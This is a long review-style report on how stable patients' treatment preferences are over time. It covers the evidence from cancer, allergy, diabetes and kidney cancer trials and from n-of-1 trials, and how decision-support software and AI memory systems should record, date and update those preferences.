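Evidence that patients adapt to side effects is harder to interpret, because it often comes from surveys that compare different people. In *Evaluating Patient Preferences for Clinical Trial Endpoints in Early-Stage Cancer*, Mickle, Simbulan and colleagues (2026) gave a discrete choice experiment to 103 Canadians who had been treated for cancer. All groups wanted to avoid severe short-term side effects, but this preference was stronger among people who had experienced only mild ones. Their odds of choosing a treatment were 23 times higher if its side effects were mild or absent than if they were severe (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 83). For people who had experienced moderate or severe side effects, the odds were five times higher (3.3 to 8.3).

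People who had bad side effects may have discovered that they could cope, or those who most feared side effects may have chosen gentler treatments to begin with. A survey at one point in time cannot separate these possibilities. Spaich, Kinder and colleagues (2018), in *Patient Preferences Regarding Chemotherapy in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, found no significant difference among 100 women between the importance that those who had already had chemotherapy and those who had not gave to side effects such as hair loss and nerve damage.

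### Months of living with a treatment

*Patient preferences in the treatment of children with pollen-related allergic rhinitis* (Tameeris-Kooiman, Bohnen and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences of 139 patients aged 6 to 18 before and after three months of treatment in a Dutch hay fever trial. The trial assigned treatments at random, so the children had no choice of their own to justify. About 60% kept the same favorite.

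At the start, the groups did not differ significantly in what they preferred. By the end, each group had moved a little toward the treatment it had been taking:

| Treatment received | Preferred it at the start | Preferred it at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Antihistamine tablets when needed | 64% | 73% |
| Steroid nasal spray every day | 21% | 26% |
| Steroid nasal spray when needed | 26% | 34% |

These increases amount to two to four children in each group. Those children may have grown used to the treatment or discovered that it suited them, but the researchers did not establish which. Of the children who used the spray daily and stated a preference, however, 73% would still rather have taken medicine only when they needed it.

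The 40% who changed their favorite are also hard to interpret. Nobody asked the children the same question twice within a few days, so there is no way to tell how many would have changed their answer without treatment. Many already had experience with the medicines, since nearly half had used both tablets and a nasal spray the year before. Each child took only one of the three treatments during the trial, which gave them less basis for comparison than trying several in turn would have.

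Men with advanced prostate cancer became less sure of their treatment over time. In *Satisfaction with treatment decision-making and long-term experiences of life-prolonging treatments*, Routier Cañigueral, Wennman-Larsen and colleagues (2026) followed 122 men in Sweden for an average of 18 months. The share who would choose the same treatment again fell from 73.8% to 65.6% (P = 0.04). Among the 66 men who received only one line of treatment, it fell from 86.4% to 71.2%.

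The fall in these figures suggests that patients do not always come to defend their choices. But the men had not turned against their treatment. More of the change was toward "maybe" than "no", and their overall ratings of the treatment did not change significantly.

The first questionnaire came at the start of treatment, when the men could say little more than whether they agreed with the decision. By the last one, many were sicker, and 39 of the 122 died within two years. The drug may have stopped working, or it may never have worked as well as they had hoped. Either would lower the benefit a man saw in his treatment without changing how he weighed benefit against side effects. The study had no comparison group to help separate these causes, and it left out men who completed fewer than three questionnaires, probably including some of the sickest.

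### Which preferences hold and which move

How stable a preference appears depends partly on how researchers ask about it. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020) questioned frail older people (median age 84) up to three times over six months. Participants rated the importance of six aims, including living longer, staying independent and being comfortable, from 0 to 4. Depending on the aim, 61% to 86% of people kept their rating within one point, but 82% changed their minds at least once about which aim mattered most.

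Both results can be true because most people rated five of the six aims as important. With so many near the top, a slight shift can put a different one first. The researchers were also stricter about rankings, since they allowed a rating to move by a point but counted any new first choice as a change. A doctor who hears that independence matters to a patient can probably still rely on that in six months, but should be more careful about assuming it still matters most.

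Living longer was the least stable of the six aims. Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019), in *The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer*, asked 104 patients with a life expectancy of six months or less to choose between care that extended life and care that relieved pain. Over one to three months, 68% never changed their answer. The others moved in both directions, and one patient switched at every monthly interview. After a month, 29% of those who did not describe themselves as terminally ill had changed their preference, compared with 12.5% of those who did. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it makes sense that people would be less settled before they had taken in their prognosis.

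Interviews with 17 of the frail older people support that reading. When their preferences changed, the cause was usually a new awareness of their health. Experience of care more often strengthened their existing preferences. One man whose family and doctors looked after him well at home became more certain that he wanted to stay there, and a woman who had disliked hospital became more certain that she did not want to go back.

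Rankings of side effects seem to change more easily. Islam, Anggondowati and colleagues (2019), in *Patient preferences of chemotherapy treatment options and tolerance of chemotherapy side effects*, interviewed 168 American patients with advanced lung cancer at least twice, first when they enrolled and last after more chemotherapy. The share who most wanted to avoid fatigue rose from 11.9% to 25.6%, while the share who chose breathlessness, at first the most common answer, fell from 28.7% to 20.8%. Patients could well have learned from chemotherapy how bad fatigue can be. This matters for tools such as PETRUSHKA, which work from a ranking of side effects, although people with depression may not change their rankings as much.

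The same patients said whether they would tolerate side effects for no time, months or years to reach a personal goal. Nearly half (48%) gave a different answer at the last interview, but the changes largely canceled out (P = 0.48). Of the 25 who first said "no time", 20 later said months or years. Of the 70 who first said "years", 34 later gave a shorter time. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, so some of these changes may have nothing to do with chemotherapy.

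There is little research on why people change their minds. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and notes that a significant minority of older people change their wishes about life-sustaining treatment and place of death. Most of the studies counted changes in treatment preferences. Only three followed people over time with open-ended interviews, which are better suited to finding out why preferences change.

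On this evidence, patients' broad aims, such as comfort and independence, usually stay the same for months, though a wish to live longer is less settled. Patients are more likely to change how they rank several things that all matter to them, their opinions about an unfamiliar side effect, and any preferences they state in severe pain. Whether they accept a treatment such as chemotherapy seems to depend more on whether it is already part of their plan than on what having it is like. All of this evidence concerns cancer, childbirth, hay fever and old age, and people taking antidepressants could behave differently.

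A later preference is not always better than an earlier one. A woman in labor knows how much it hurts, but the pain may keep her from considering her reasons for avoiding anesthesia. A month later she can consider those reasons calmly, but she has to rely on her memory of the pain. As Jansen and colleagues note in their radiotherapy study, people remember the most intense and the final moments of an experience and pay little attention to how long it lasted. Most people would agree that the clinician should give her the epidural when she asks for it, because she has the right to decide about her own body. That right does not depend on whether her preference in labor is truer than the one she held a month before.

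## What goes wrong when a tool keeps the first answer

Suppose a patient with depression is choosing between three hypothetical drugs. At her first visit she says that relief matters more to her than avoiding side effects, and the software records this as w = 0.7. The utility formula, w × benefit + (1 − w) × tolerability, then puts drug A first:

| Drug | Benefit | Tolerability | Utility at w = 0.7 | If A's tolerability is really 0.10 | If w falls to 0.45 |
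|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.680 | 0.590 | 0.580 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.655 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.571 |

She stops taking A after three weeks. Perhaps her body tolerates it much worse than most people's do, so its tolerability for her is 0.10 instead of 0.40, and C is the best drug for her. Or perhaps the side effects were what her doctor predicted, but she minds them more than she expected, so w has fallen to 0.45 and she should take B.

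A tool that never updates will recommend A again, and one that only crosses A off will recommend C, the next drug on its list. That works if she tolerates A badly, but if her priorities have changed, C is the worst of the three drugs for her. It is as hard to tolerate as A and relieves depression slightly less, so no change in her priorities could make it better than A. She could spend another six to eight weeks on C before finding this out.

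### A guess stored as a fact

The problem in this example began before she started treatment. She had never taken an antidepressant, so her 0.7 was partly a guess, but the software stored it exactly as it would have stored the answer of someone who had tried four.

Patients' first answers can differ greatly from their later ones. Most of the lung cancer patients who first told Islam and colleagues that they would tolerate side effects for "no time" later gave a longer time. Software that applied the first answer literally would have steered them away from treatments they might have come to accept.

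The remedy is to store a range with each answer and to make it wider for side effects the patient has never had. Suppose the patient's answer is compatible with any w from 0.5 to 0.9, all equally likely. The average is still 0.7, and A still has the highest expected utility, so the range does not change the first prescription. But there is a one in four chance that w is below 0.6, in which case B would suit her better. Software that stores the range can flag w to be checked after a few weeks. It can also give a later answer more weight, because the range records how uncertain the first one was.

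### Old preferences without dates

A record might say that a patient wants to avoid drugs that make her sleepy. She may have said so last week, or six years ago when she was driving a night bus. If the entry has no date and no reason, software will treat it as what she wants today.

Patients' preferences for end-of-life care can change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences stayed stable but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. Khaleghparast, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, include a Canadian study of 250 deceased patients' records. Many of those records first specified full resuscitation and later comfort-focused care. A doctor working from an undated copy of the earlier entry could have done the opposite of what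 the patient wanted.

Chatbots that save facts about their users can create undated entries without anyone intending it. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved about 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. By their count, 41% of the entries contained health information, and users had explicitly asked for fewer than 5% of all entries. Some entries recorded a passing complaint as a lasting trait. For example, a question about a cough became a note that the user has a persistent cough.

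This is good evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how common it is. Zaman and Hoque give examples of lost dates but do not count cases. Most of the health entries recorded details such as age or occupation that users had mentioned in a health question, and only 4% described symptoms. OpenAI has also upgraded ChatGPT's memory since then.

Adding a date helps, but software also has to recognize when later information makes an old entry obsolete. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *STALE* with 400 invented scenarios. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, without saying anything about cycling. The researchers asked models whether the old fact still held. They also asked one question that assumed it did, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan, and another whose answer depended on the change, such as a request for a commuting plan.

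The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time. When the old and new information concerned the same fact, it recognized the change in 92% of cases if asked directly, but when a question assumed the old fact, it challenged that assumption in only 30%. Doctors often ask questions like that. For example, "Since she hates feeling sleepy, what should we try next?" doesn't prompt the model to check whether she still does.

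The systems often failed when they should have revised an entry, rather than when they looked it up. In one memory system, the outdated entry was among the top search results in about 60% of cases when the new information arrived, but the system identified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that rechecks older entries when new information arrives and marks each as active, stale or unknown. It raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, from 8.7% to 68.0%, with especially large gains on questions that assumed an outdated fact. On questions that required the model to apply the new facts unprompted, the prototype scored 32% to 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scenarios covered everyday topics, and nobody seems to have run a similar test on treatment preferences.

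Some health tools already have simpler safeguards. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a health coach that compares each new memory with the existing ones and applies a "shelf life" filter. Depending on the question, it searches the user's current state, a particular period or the whole history. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a mental health assistant that keeps the latest update on each topic separate from older ones. Keeping the old entries makes sense for treatment preferences too, because what a patient said before her first tablet is still useful as long as nobody mistakes it for what she thinks now.

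### Average priorities in place of missing ones

Sometimes a patient skips the question about priorities, or nobody asks it. The software still needs a value for w, but using the population average can give some patients the wrong recommendation. Suppose w is 0.9 for half of patients and 0.5 for the other half. The average is 0.7, so the tool recommends A to everyone whose answer is missing. A is the better option for patients at 0.9, for whom it scores 0.76 to B's 0.61, but patients at 0.5 should get B, which scores 0.65 to A's 0.60.

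Real patients can be just as divided. When Khaleghparast and colleagues pooled studies of heart failure, 48.8% of patients wanted life-sustaining treatment, and individual studies ranged from 14% to 81%. Some of that spread must come from studies asking different questions in different countries. Even so, a doctor who knows only the average could predict a patient's preference only about as well as chance.

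PETRUSHKA's equal thirds are also a default, but its developers chose and published them, whereas language models have defaults that nobody chose. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two cases, one in cancer care and one involving chest discomfort. Each case came with either no stated preference or one of 12 statements from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models rated how aggressive their recommendations were, from 1 to 5. With no stated preference, the average was 2.0 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro and 3.5 for GPT-5.2. A patient who stated no preference could therefore get different advice depending on which model her clinic used.

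Stating a preference changed the four models' ratings less than their explanations suggested. Every explanation mentioned the patient's values, but the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. When Basu expected a preference to move the rating in a particular direction, it did so in 62.5% to 100% of cases, again depending on the model. Instructing GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning slightly reduced the shift. Having it score each option against several criteria increased the shift, but the increase was not statistically significant.

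This was a small pilot. Basu ran each prompt once, the models graded themselves, and newer models have since replaced them. A small shift also isn't always wrong, because some preferences have little to do with how aggressive a treatment should be. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a recommendation reflects a patient's preference because it mentions it. One that begins "given your wish for fewer side effects" may be the same recommendation the patient would have received without that wish.

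A better way to handle a missing answer is to leave it missing and rank the drugs at both a low and a high w. If the same drug ranks first both times, the answer doesn't matter; otherwise, the clinician should ask. For the three drugs here, the clinician needs to know only whether w is above or below 0.6, which might take one question about how much relief the patient would give up for milder side effects.

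### From one bad drug to a whole class

A patient stops taking sertraline because of nausea, and her record says she "does not tolerate SSRIs", the class of antidepressants that includes sertraline. This is partly reasonable, because drugs in a class tend to share side effects. Her reaction should lower the estimate of how well she will tolerate other SSRIs, but by less than it lowers the estimate for sertraline.

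The size of that adjustment can decide what she takes next. Suppose A and C belong to the same class and the patient has found that A's tolerability for her is 0.10. If the software lowers C's tolerability from 0.40 to the same 0.10, C's utility falls to 0.576 and B becomes the best choice. If it lowers C's tolerability only to 0.30, C's utility is 0.636 and C remains the best choice.

Medical records already have a version of this problem, since most people listed as allergic to penicillin tolerate the drug when doctors test them. For preference software, there seem to be warnings but no documented clinical cases. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI systems with memory, lists the risk that an assistant treats a past change of medication as a reusable rule and recommends similar changes without checking the patient's current condition. It also covers the opposite mistake of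 continuing to endorse a previously effective drug even after pregnancy, aging or a new illness has made it risky.

The remedy is to record what happened and leave generalizing for later. "Stopped sertraline 50 mg after 12 days because of nausea; mood not yet better" takes a few seconds longer to write than "does not tolerate SSRIs", but it lets the next clinician judge whether a lower dose, a slower start or a related drug is worth trying.

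### Drugs that never come back

A tool that removes a drug from a patient's options may never restore it. The patient might have stopped drug A because she started at too high a dose, or because another medicine made the nausea worse. Two years later, she may no longer take the other medicine, and drug A could be the best one for her, but the tool doesn't show it.

Delaney and colleagues describe this trap, in which people never correct a low opinion of something they don't try. A person choosing without software can at least change their mind and try it again.

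When the tool excludes a treatment, it should record the reason and a condition for lifting the exclusion, such as "reconsider at a lower dose" or "reconsider if she stops the antibiotic". An exclusion for a severe allergic reaction should stay in place until a specialist lifts it. Most reasons for stopping an antidepressant are less serious, so the tool could show the drug again with a note about what went wrong last time.

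### Predicting preferences from records and past writing

Software could also predict what a patient wants instead of asking her. Researchers developed this idea for patients who cannot answer, such as those who are unconscious. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the patient preference predictor that Rid and Wendler proposed in 2014, which would use large surveys to estimate what a patient would want from characteristics such as age, gender and religion. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* sets out a common objection, that treatment decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not those of similar people.

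*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a personalized version to meet this objection. Developers would further train a language model on material about one person, such as emails, social media posts, health records or interviews. A detailed prototype was not yet finished in 2026.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) comes closest to a working preference predictor. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Its models were right up to 70.6% of the time, more often than the participants' own partners.

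Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested in two studies whether GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could predict choices between treatments. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used 50 synthetic patients based on the answers of real people with a history of cancer. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, presented in May 2026, used 605 synthetic patients deciding which donor kidney to accept. Each question had two options, so guessing would be right half the time.

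| Decision | Earlier choices GPT-4 saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | 5 | 53% |
| Cancer treatment | 10 | 64% |
| Cancer treatment | 28 | 70.5% |
| Donor kidney | 1 | 75.5% |
| Donor kidney | 3 | 78.2% |
| Donor kidney | 5 | 80.0% |

In the kidney study, four more choices improved accuracy by less than five points. GPT-4 may have relied mostly on preferences nearly everyone shares, such as wanting a kidney that works for longer. Newer models might do better. More seriously, the researchers generated the patients from a statistical model that gave each one fixed priorities, so the study could show whether GPT-4 can infer a settled preference but not whether it can detect when a patient changes her mind.

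*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found worse results when predicting people's choices about which patient should receive a kidney. Showing language models 20 of a person's earlier choices barely improved their predictions. A small neural network trained on the same choices was right 82% of the time, so the choices contained enough information that the language models failed to use. These were moral judgments about other people, and a patient's choices about her own treatment might be easier or harder to predict.

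Health records can mislead a model trained to predict patients' preferences, because they show what doctors ordered, which may differ from what patients wanted. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes for end-of-life care agreed with the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. A model could predict those orders perfectly and still be wrong about what most of the patients wanted.

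Critics have also objected that a personalized predictor is static, because it relies on old data and cannot account for experiences that transform a person. They add that people are poor judges of their own future preferences anyway. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply that relatives also rely on old memories and often guess wrong, and that a predictor could include material from recent weeks, while an advance directive may be many years old.

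That reply is strong when the patient is unconscious and the alternative is to ask a distressed relative. It's much weaker for the antidepressant patient, because her doctor can ask her. Nothing she wrote before treatment can show how she would feel about a side effect she had never had. The accuracy figures don't address this problem, since researchers usually check predictions against what healthy or competent people say they would want in a hypothetical situation. A predictor that scored 100% on such a test would have reproduced the patient's first answer, including any mistakes in it.

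Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that software draft an advance directive for the person to correct. This would suit patients who can still speak for themselves. A tool could do the same with treatment priorities, though a patient might accept a plausible draft without much thought.

### When to ask again

There is no standard schedule for asking patients about their preferences again. *Capturing Patient Preferences for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Ancker and colleagues, 2024) draws on 63 publications and nine interviews, mostly with researchers. It found that clinics do not routinely record preferences and that most tools for doing so have been used only in research. One interviewee said preferences change between diagnosis and three months later, "once you've got your feet under you again", and then again over seven or eight years. Studies that followed up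 with patients after a visit did so at one, three and six months.

A calendar is easy to automate but can miss what matters. The patient who gave up drug A after three weeks had stopped before the first monthly questionnaire. It makes more sense to ask when something happens that could change the answer, with a calendar as a backstop:

| Occasion | What to ask | What the answer could change |
|---|---|---|
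| First side effects | How bad are they, and would she put up with them for full relief? | This drug's tolerability, or w |
| Change of dose | Are the relief and the side effects different now? | This drug's benefit and tolerability at the new dose |
| New diagnosis | Does she still want the same things from treatment? | w, and the predictions for every drug |
| Several months without change | Would she choose this drug again? | Perhaps only the date on the entry |

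Each new answer needs a date, the drug and dose the patient was taking, and a note of how she was feeling. It also needs to be where a doctor will see it. Interviewees told Dullabh and colleagues that clinicians record preferences inconsistently, often in parts of the electronic record that others don't know to open. Patients could catch many outdated entries if they could read and correct their own. AHRQ still lists this access among the practices health systems need to establish.

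Leaving the checking to clinicians would be risky. In their article on generative AI, Dullabh and colleagues cite a study in which 35% to 45% of primary care doctors reviewing AI-written messages sent erroneous ones without any edits.

The time needed to repeat a tool's questions depends on how many there are. PETRUSHKA takes three minutes, so repeating it at one, three and six months would add nine minutes per patient, or 75 hours for a practice with 500 such patients. Most of that would be the patients' time, but someone also has to read and discuss the answers. An interviewee warned that patients who fill in a form and never hear about it again will see it as "one more thing they were asked to do".

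Clinics can reduce the work in several ways. In one interviewee's questionnaire, patients rank what matters most to them and then answer questions only about the areas at the top. Another interviewee suggested sending automated messages first and phoning only the people who don't reply. Nurses and medical assistants can ask some of the questions. In the cancer study by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy largely leveled off after about ten questions, which hints that long questionnaires may add little, at least for that model.

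Even a short questionnaire can come at a bad time. A patient in her second week on an antidepressant may have nausea but no relief yet, and her answer may reflect that week more than what she wants from treatment. Women in labor changed their minds about anesthesia and then changed back. Software that replaced each old answer with the newest one would record such temporary preferences as lasting ones, which could be worse than never asking again.

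It is best for the tool to keep answers from several moments and compare them. Suppose a patient's w is 0.7 before treatment, 0.4 in the second week and 0.65 in the eighth, and she tolerates drug A about as well as predicted. A tool that keeps only the latest answer would have recommended switching to B in week 2. Averaging the three answers gives 0.58, which also favors B, even though A was the better choice on two of the three occasions. If the tool stores each answer with its date and circumstances, her doctor can see that she gave the low one while nauseated and ask her about it.

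A tool could also wait for a second answer before it treats a change as lasting. *Remembering Is Not Enough* uses a similar rule to judge whether an assistant's advice comes too early. Under this rule, a user moves to the next stage of recovery only after two separate messages show progress, but any new crisis returns the user to the acute stage immediately.

The software should wait for a second answer before it infers a patient's priorities, but this should not delay her treatment decisions. If she wants to stop a drug in week 2, she can, and her doctor can record that she was nauseated and that the drug had not yet had time to work. Without that record, the software might still rank strong drugs low for her two years later because of how she felt in those two weeks.

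## Trying treatments before choosing one

A patient who reconsiders her preferences after two months on one drug still has to imagine what the others would be like. In the TriMaster trial, people in the UK with type 2 diabetes took three drugs for four months each, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. *Patient preference for second and third line therapies in type 2 diabetes* (Shields, Angwin and colleagues, 2022) reports the rankings.

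### Three diabetes drugs, taken blind

The participants already took metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, and about half also took a second drug, but their blood glucose was still too high. The researchers hid pioglitazone, sitagliptin and canagliflozin inside capsules and gave each participant all three in random order. Of the 525 participants, 458 tried all three drugs and 457 ranked them.

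Patients gave their preferences twice. The first time, they relied on memory and on notes from each four-month course. The researchers then told them their weight and HbA1c on each drug and asked again. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months.

Average HbA1c was nearly the same on all three drugs, so the averages gave a doctor little reason to favor one. Individual patients differed a great deal:

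| Drug | First choice before seeing results | First choice after seeing results | Had their lowest HbA1c on it | Had fewest side effects on it | Weighed least on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pioglitazone | 24% | 25% | 44% | 49% | 5% |
| Sitagliptin | 33% | 35% | 37% | 62% | 19% |
| Canagliflozin | 37% | 38% | 30% | 50% | 77% |

The last three columns include ties, so they can add up to more than 100%. A few participants had no favorite.

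After seeing their results, 27% of participants changed their preferred treatment. The changes went in every direction and largely canceled out, so the total preferring each treatment stayed about the same. Most of those who changed cited HbA1c, although 24 of the 43 who switched their preference to canagliflozin gave weight as a reason.

The share of participants who preferred the drug that gave them their lowest HbA1c rose from 53% before they saw their results to 70% afterward. Random choice would have matched that drug about 37% of the time, slightly more than a third because of the ties. Patients therefore did better than chance even without their results, perhaps because they felt better when their glucose was lower. About half said they chose their favorite because they felt better on it, and 38% because it had fewer side effects.

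The further rise to 70% is weaker evidence of what people learn from taking a drug, because doctors teach people with diabetes that a lower HbA1c is better, and the researchers had just told the participants which drug produced it. Patients choosing an antidepressant have no blood test that shows which one worked best.

Shields and colleagues compare the patients' choices with giving everyone canagliflozin, the most popular drug. That would have put only 30% of people on the drug that gave them their lowest HbA1c and 50% on the one that gave them the fewest side effects, compared with 70% and 67% when patients chose. Other drugs make stronger comparisons. Giving everyone pioglitazone would have achieved 44% on HbA1c, and giving everyone sitagliptin would have achieved 62% on side effects. Patients' choices still did much better on HbA1c, but only five points better on side effects. The best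 argument for letting patients choose is that no single drug did well on both measures.

Each participant also tried each drug only once. A patient's HbA1c may have been lowest on sitagliptin because the drug suited her, or because she happened to eat better during those four months. *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* (Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid, 2026) notes that people who seem to respond to a treatment the first time they try it often don't respond the second time. Some of the 70% were probably on a drug that had done better only by chance.

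### How much weight mattered

Before taking any of the drugs, 86% of participants said weight was important or very important in choosing one. At the end, 45% chose the drug on which they weighed least, compared with about a third expected by chance. The first figure measures how important people said weight was and the second measures which drug they chose, so the difference between them doesn't show that experience taught people to care less about weight.

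On the questionnaire, a patient could rate weight, glucose and side effects all as important, but at the end she had to choose one drug and accept all its effects. Suppose she weighs 2 kg less on canagliflozin, but her HbA1c is 5 mmol/mol lower on sitagliptin. If losing 1 kg is worth as much to her as lowering her HbA1c by 2 mmol/mol, canagliflozin's weight advantage is worth 4 mmol/mol to her, less than sitagliptin's advantage of 5 mmol/mol. She chooses sitagliptin, even though she cares about weight as much as she did before.

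The drugs also changed weight only modestly. On average, people lost 2 kg on canagliflozin and gained 0.4 kg on sitagliptin and 1.9 kg on pioglitazone. Shields and colleagues note that in earlier discrete choice experiments, weight loss influenced choices mainly when it exceeded 3 kg. Participants may have learned that these drugs would not change their weight much, without changing their priorities. To detect a change in priorities, the researchers would have needed to give participants the same trade-offs before and after treatment.

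### Two drugs for kidney cancer

In *Randomized, controlled, double-blind, cross-over trial assessing treatment preference for pazopanib versus sunitinib*, Escudier, Porta and colleagues used a similar method for drugs that are much harder to live with. Their trial, PISCES, enrolled people with advanced kidney cancer who had not yet had drug treatment for it. Each took pazopanib for ten weeks and sunitinib for ten weeks, with two weeks off in between. Patients normally take sunitinib for four weeks and then stop for two, so the researchers gave them placebo capsules during those breaks so that the schedule wouldn't reveal which drug they were taking.

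After taking both drugs, 70% of patients preferred pazopanib, 22% preferred sunitinib and 8% had no preference. *Cost-effectiveness of pazopanib versus sunitinib for metastatic renal cell carcinoma* reports that the researchers had asked patients to assume the drugs were equally effective. They therefore held benefit constant in the utility formula and asked about tolerability.

The order in which patients took the drugs made a large difference:

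| Order | Preferred pazopanib | Preferred sunitinib | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pazopanib first (54 patients) | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Sunitinib first (60 patients) | 62% | 32% | 7% |

The ASCO Post's *Crossover Trial Indicates Preference for Pazopanib Over Sunitinib* reports that, overall, 54% of patients preferred whichever drug they took first and 38% whichever they took second. Randomizing the order balances out this order effect for the group as a whole. Pazopanib led by 69 percentage points among patients who took it first and by 30 among those who took it second. The average is 49 points, the official estimate in the EU Clinical Trials Register's *A randomized double-blind cross-over patient preference study of pazopanib vs. sunitinib* (2016).

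A patient tries two drugs in only one order, so she cannot average out the effect of order. If she preferred her first drug, it may have suited her better, or she may have been healthier when she took it. Fatigue scores in the register, on a scale from 0 to 52, suggest that timing mattered. In the first ten weeks, fatigue worsened about equally on pazopanib (4.6 points) and sunitinib (4.4). In the second ten weeks, it worsened by 3.6 points on pazopanib and 7.3 on sunitinib. TriMaster showed little sign of an order effect, perhaps because diabetes changes less over a year than advanced kidney cancer does over five months. In that trial, 37% of patients preferred their first drug, 33% their second and 30% their third, a difference that could easily be chance.

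The main analysis of PISCES included only 114 of the 169 patients who entered the trial. Patients had to take both drugs, fill in the questionnaire and reach the switch without their cancer progressing. These criteria excluded people with strong reasons for a preference. During the first course, 17 patients stopped because of side effects, ten on pazopanib and seven on sunitinib. They had found one drug intolerable but never tried the other.

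The missing patients probably do not change the overall result. Escudier and colleagues report that pazopanib was also preferred in a planned analysis of everyone who entered the trial. Even if all 55 missing patients had preferred sunitinib, the drugs would have tied at 80 patients each.

GlaxoSmithKline, which sold pazopanib at the time, paid for the trial and employed several of its authors. The register now lists Novartis, which later took over the drug. Blinding protects against some of the bias this could cause, but not against bias from the trial's design. Each course of sunitinib ended after four weeks of continuous dosing, when side effects were probably at their worst, so patients may have remembered the drug as worse than if the course had ended with a break. Asking patients to assume the drugs were equally effective also favors the one with milder side effects.

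Although 70% of patients preferred pazopanib, the next patient may prefer sunitinib. Of the 25 people who chose sunitinib, 16 said that less diarrhea had influenced them, compared with 21 of the 80 who chose pazopanib. A patient whose job keeps her far from a bathroom might reasonably choose sunitinib for that reason.

### Testing treatments in one patient

To find out whether a treatment suits her, a patient has to switch back and forth between it and an alternative, as in an n-of-1 trial. The PREEMPT study in northern California let people with chronic muscle, joint or bone pain set up such trials with a phone app called Trialist. *The PREEMPT study* (Barr, Marois and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure.

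The patient and clinician first met to choose two regimens to compare. They could pick acetaminophen, an anti-inflammatory such as ibuprofen, an opioid, massage, meditation or exercise, alone or in combination. The software blocked unsafe combinations, such as two products containing acetaminophen. Most patients and clinicians chose one regimen that was the same as the patient's current treatment, or close to it, and another that included something new.

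Next they decide how long each period will last and how many there will be. In PREEMPT, each period lasted one or two weeks and the patient took each regimen two, three or four times, for a total of four to 12 weeks. More periods give a more reliable answer, but patients are more likely to lose interest.

The app then randomizes the order of the two regimens within each pair of periods. The order matters because pain can drift up or down by itself. Suppose two regimens, A and B, work equally well, but the patient's pain eases by half a point from each period to the next for some other reason. If she takes them in the order AABB, B will look one point better. ABAB cuts the error to half a point, and ABBA removes it. No order protects against every kind of drift, but frequent switching helps.

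The effects of one treatment can also last into the next period. A dose of acetaminophen wears off within hours, but the benefits of an exercise program could last for weeks, and in a trial with short periods some of them would show up in the results for the other regimen. One remedy is a washout, a gap with no treatment, but this can be unpleasant or unsafe for someone in pain. Another is to keep treating but ignore data from the first few days after each switch. TriMaster similarly measured HbA1c at the end of each four-month course, when it reflected little of the previous drug.

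Every day, the app prompted patients to rate their pain, how much it interfered with their lives, and their fatigue, drowsiness, sleep problems, trouble thinking and constipation. Staff contacted those who completed fewer than four questionnaires in a week.

For the analysis, the software compares average scores on the two regimens and works out how uncertain the difference is. Suppose a patient's pain varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and she spends n days on each regimen. If the days are independent of one another, the standard error of the difference is

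2 × √(2/n)

In a four-week trial, n is 14, the standard error is 0.76 and the 95% interval extends about 1.5 points either side of the estimate. In a 12-week trial, n is 42 and the interval shrinks to about 0.9 points either side. A drug that lowers her pain by a whole point could therefore easily fail to show a clear benefit in a four-week trial. Bad days also tend to cluster, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

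Finally, the patient and clinician look at the results and decide what to do. In PREEMPT they saw six graphs, ranging from a plain chart of daily pain to a graph of the estimated probability that one regimen was better.

Patients in PREEMPT knew which treatment they were taking, because a trial can't hide whether someone is getting a massage or a pill. Konigorski and colleagues explain that an unblinded trial compares treatments together with the patient's beliefs about them. This is a problem when measuring a drug's chemical effect. It matters less for the patient's own choice, because she will also know what she is taking after the trial, though her enthusiasm for a new treatment may fade.

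When blinding is possible, it can be simple. Brookes, Biddle and colleagues (2007, *Me's me and you's you*) ran n-of-1 trials of two painkillers for arthritis of the knee. In each two-week period, patients took tablets from two bottles, one containing a real drug and the other a placebo that looked like the alternative drug.

### What patients did with their results

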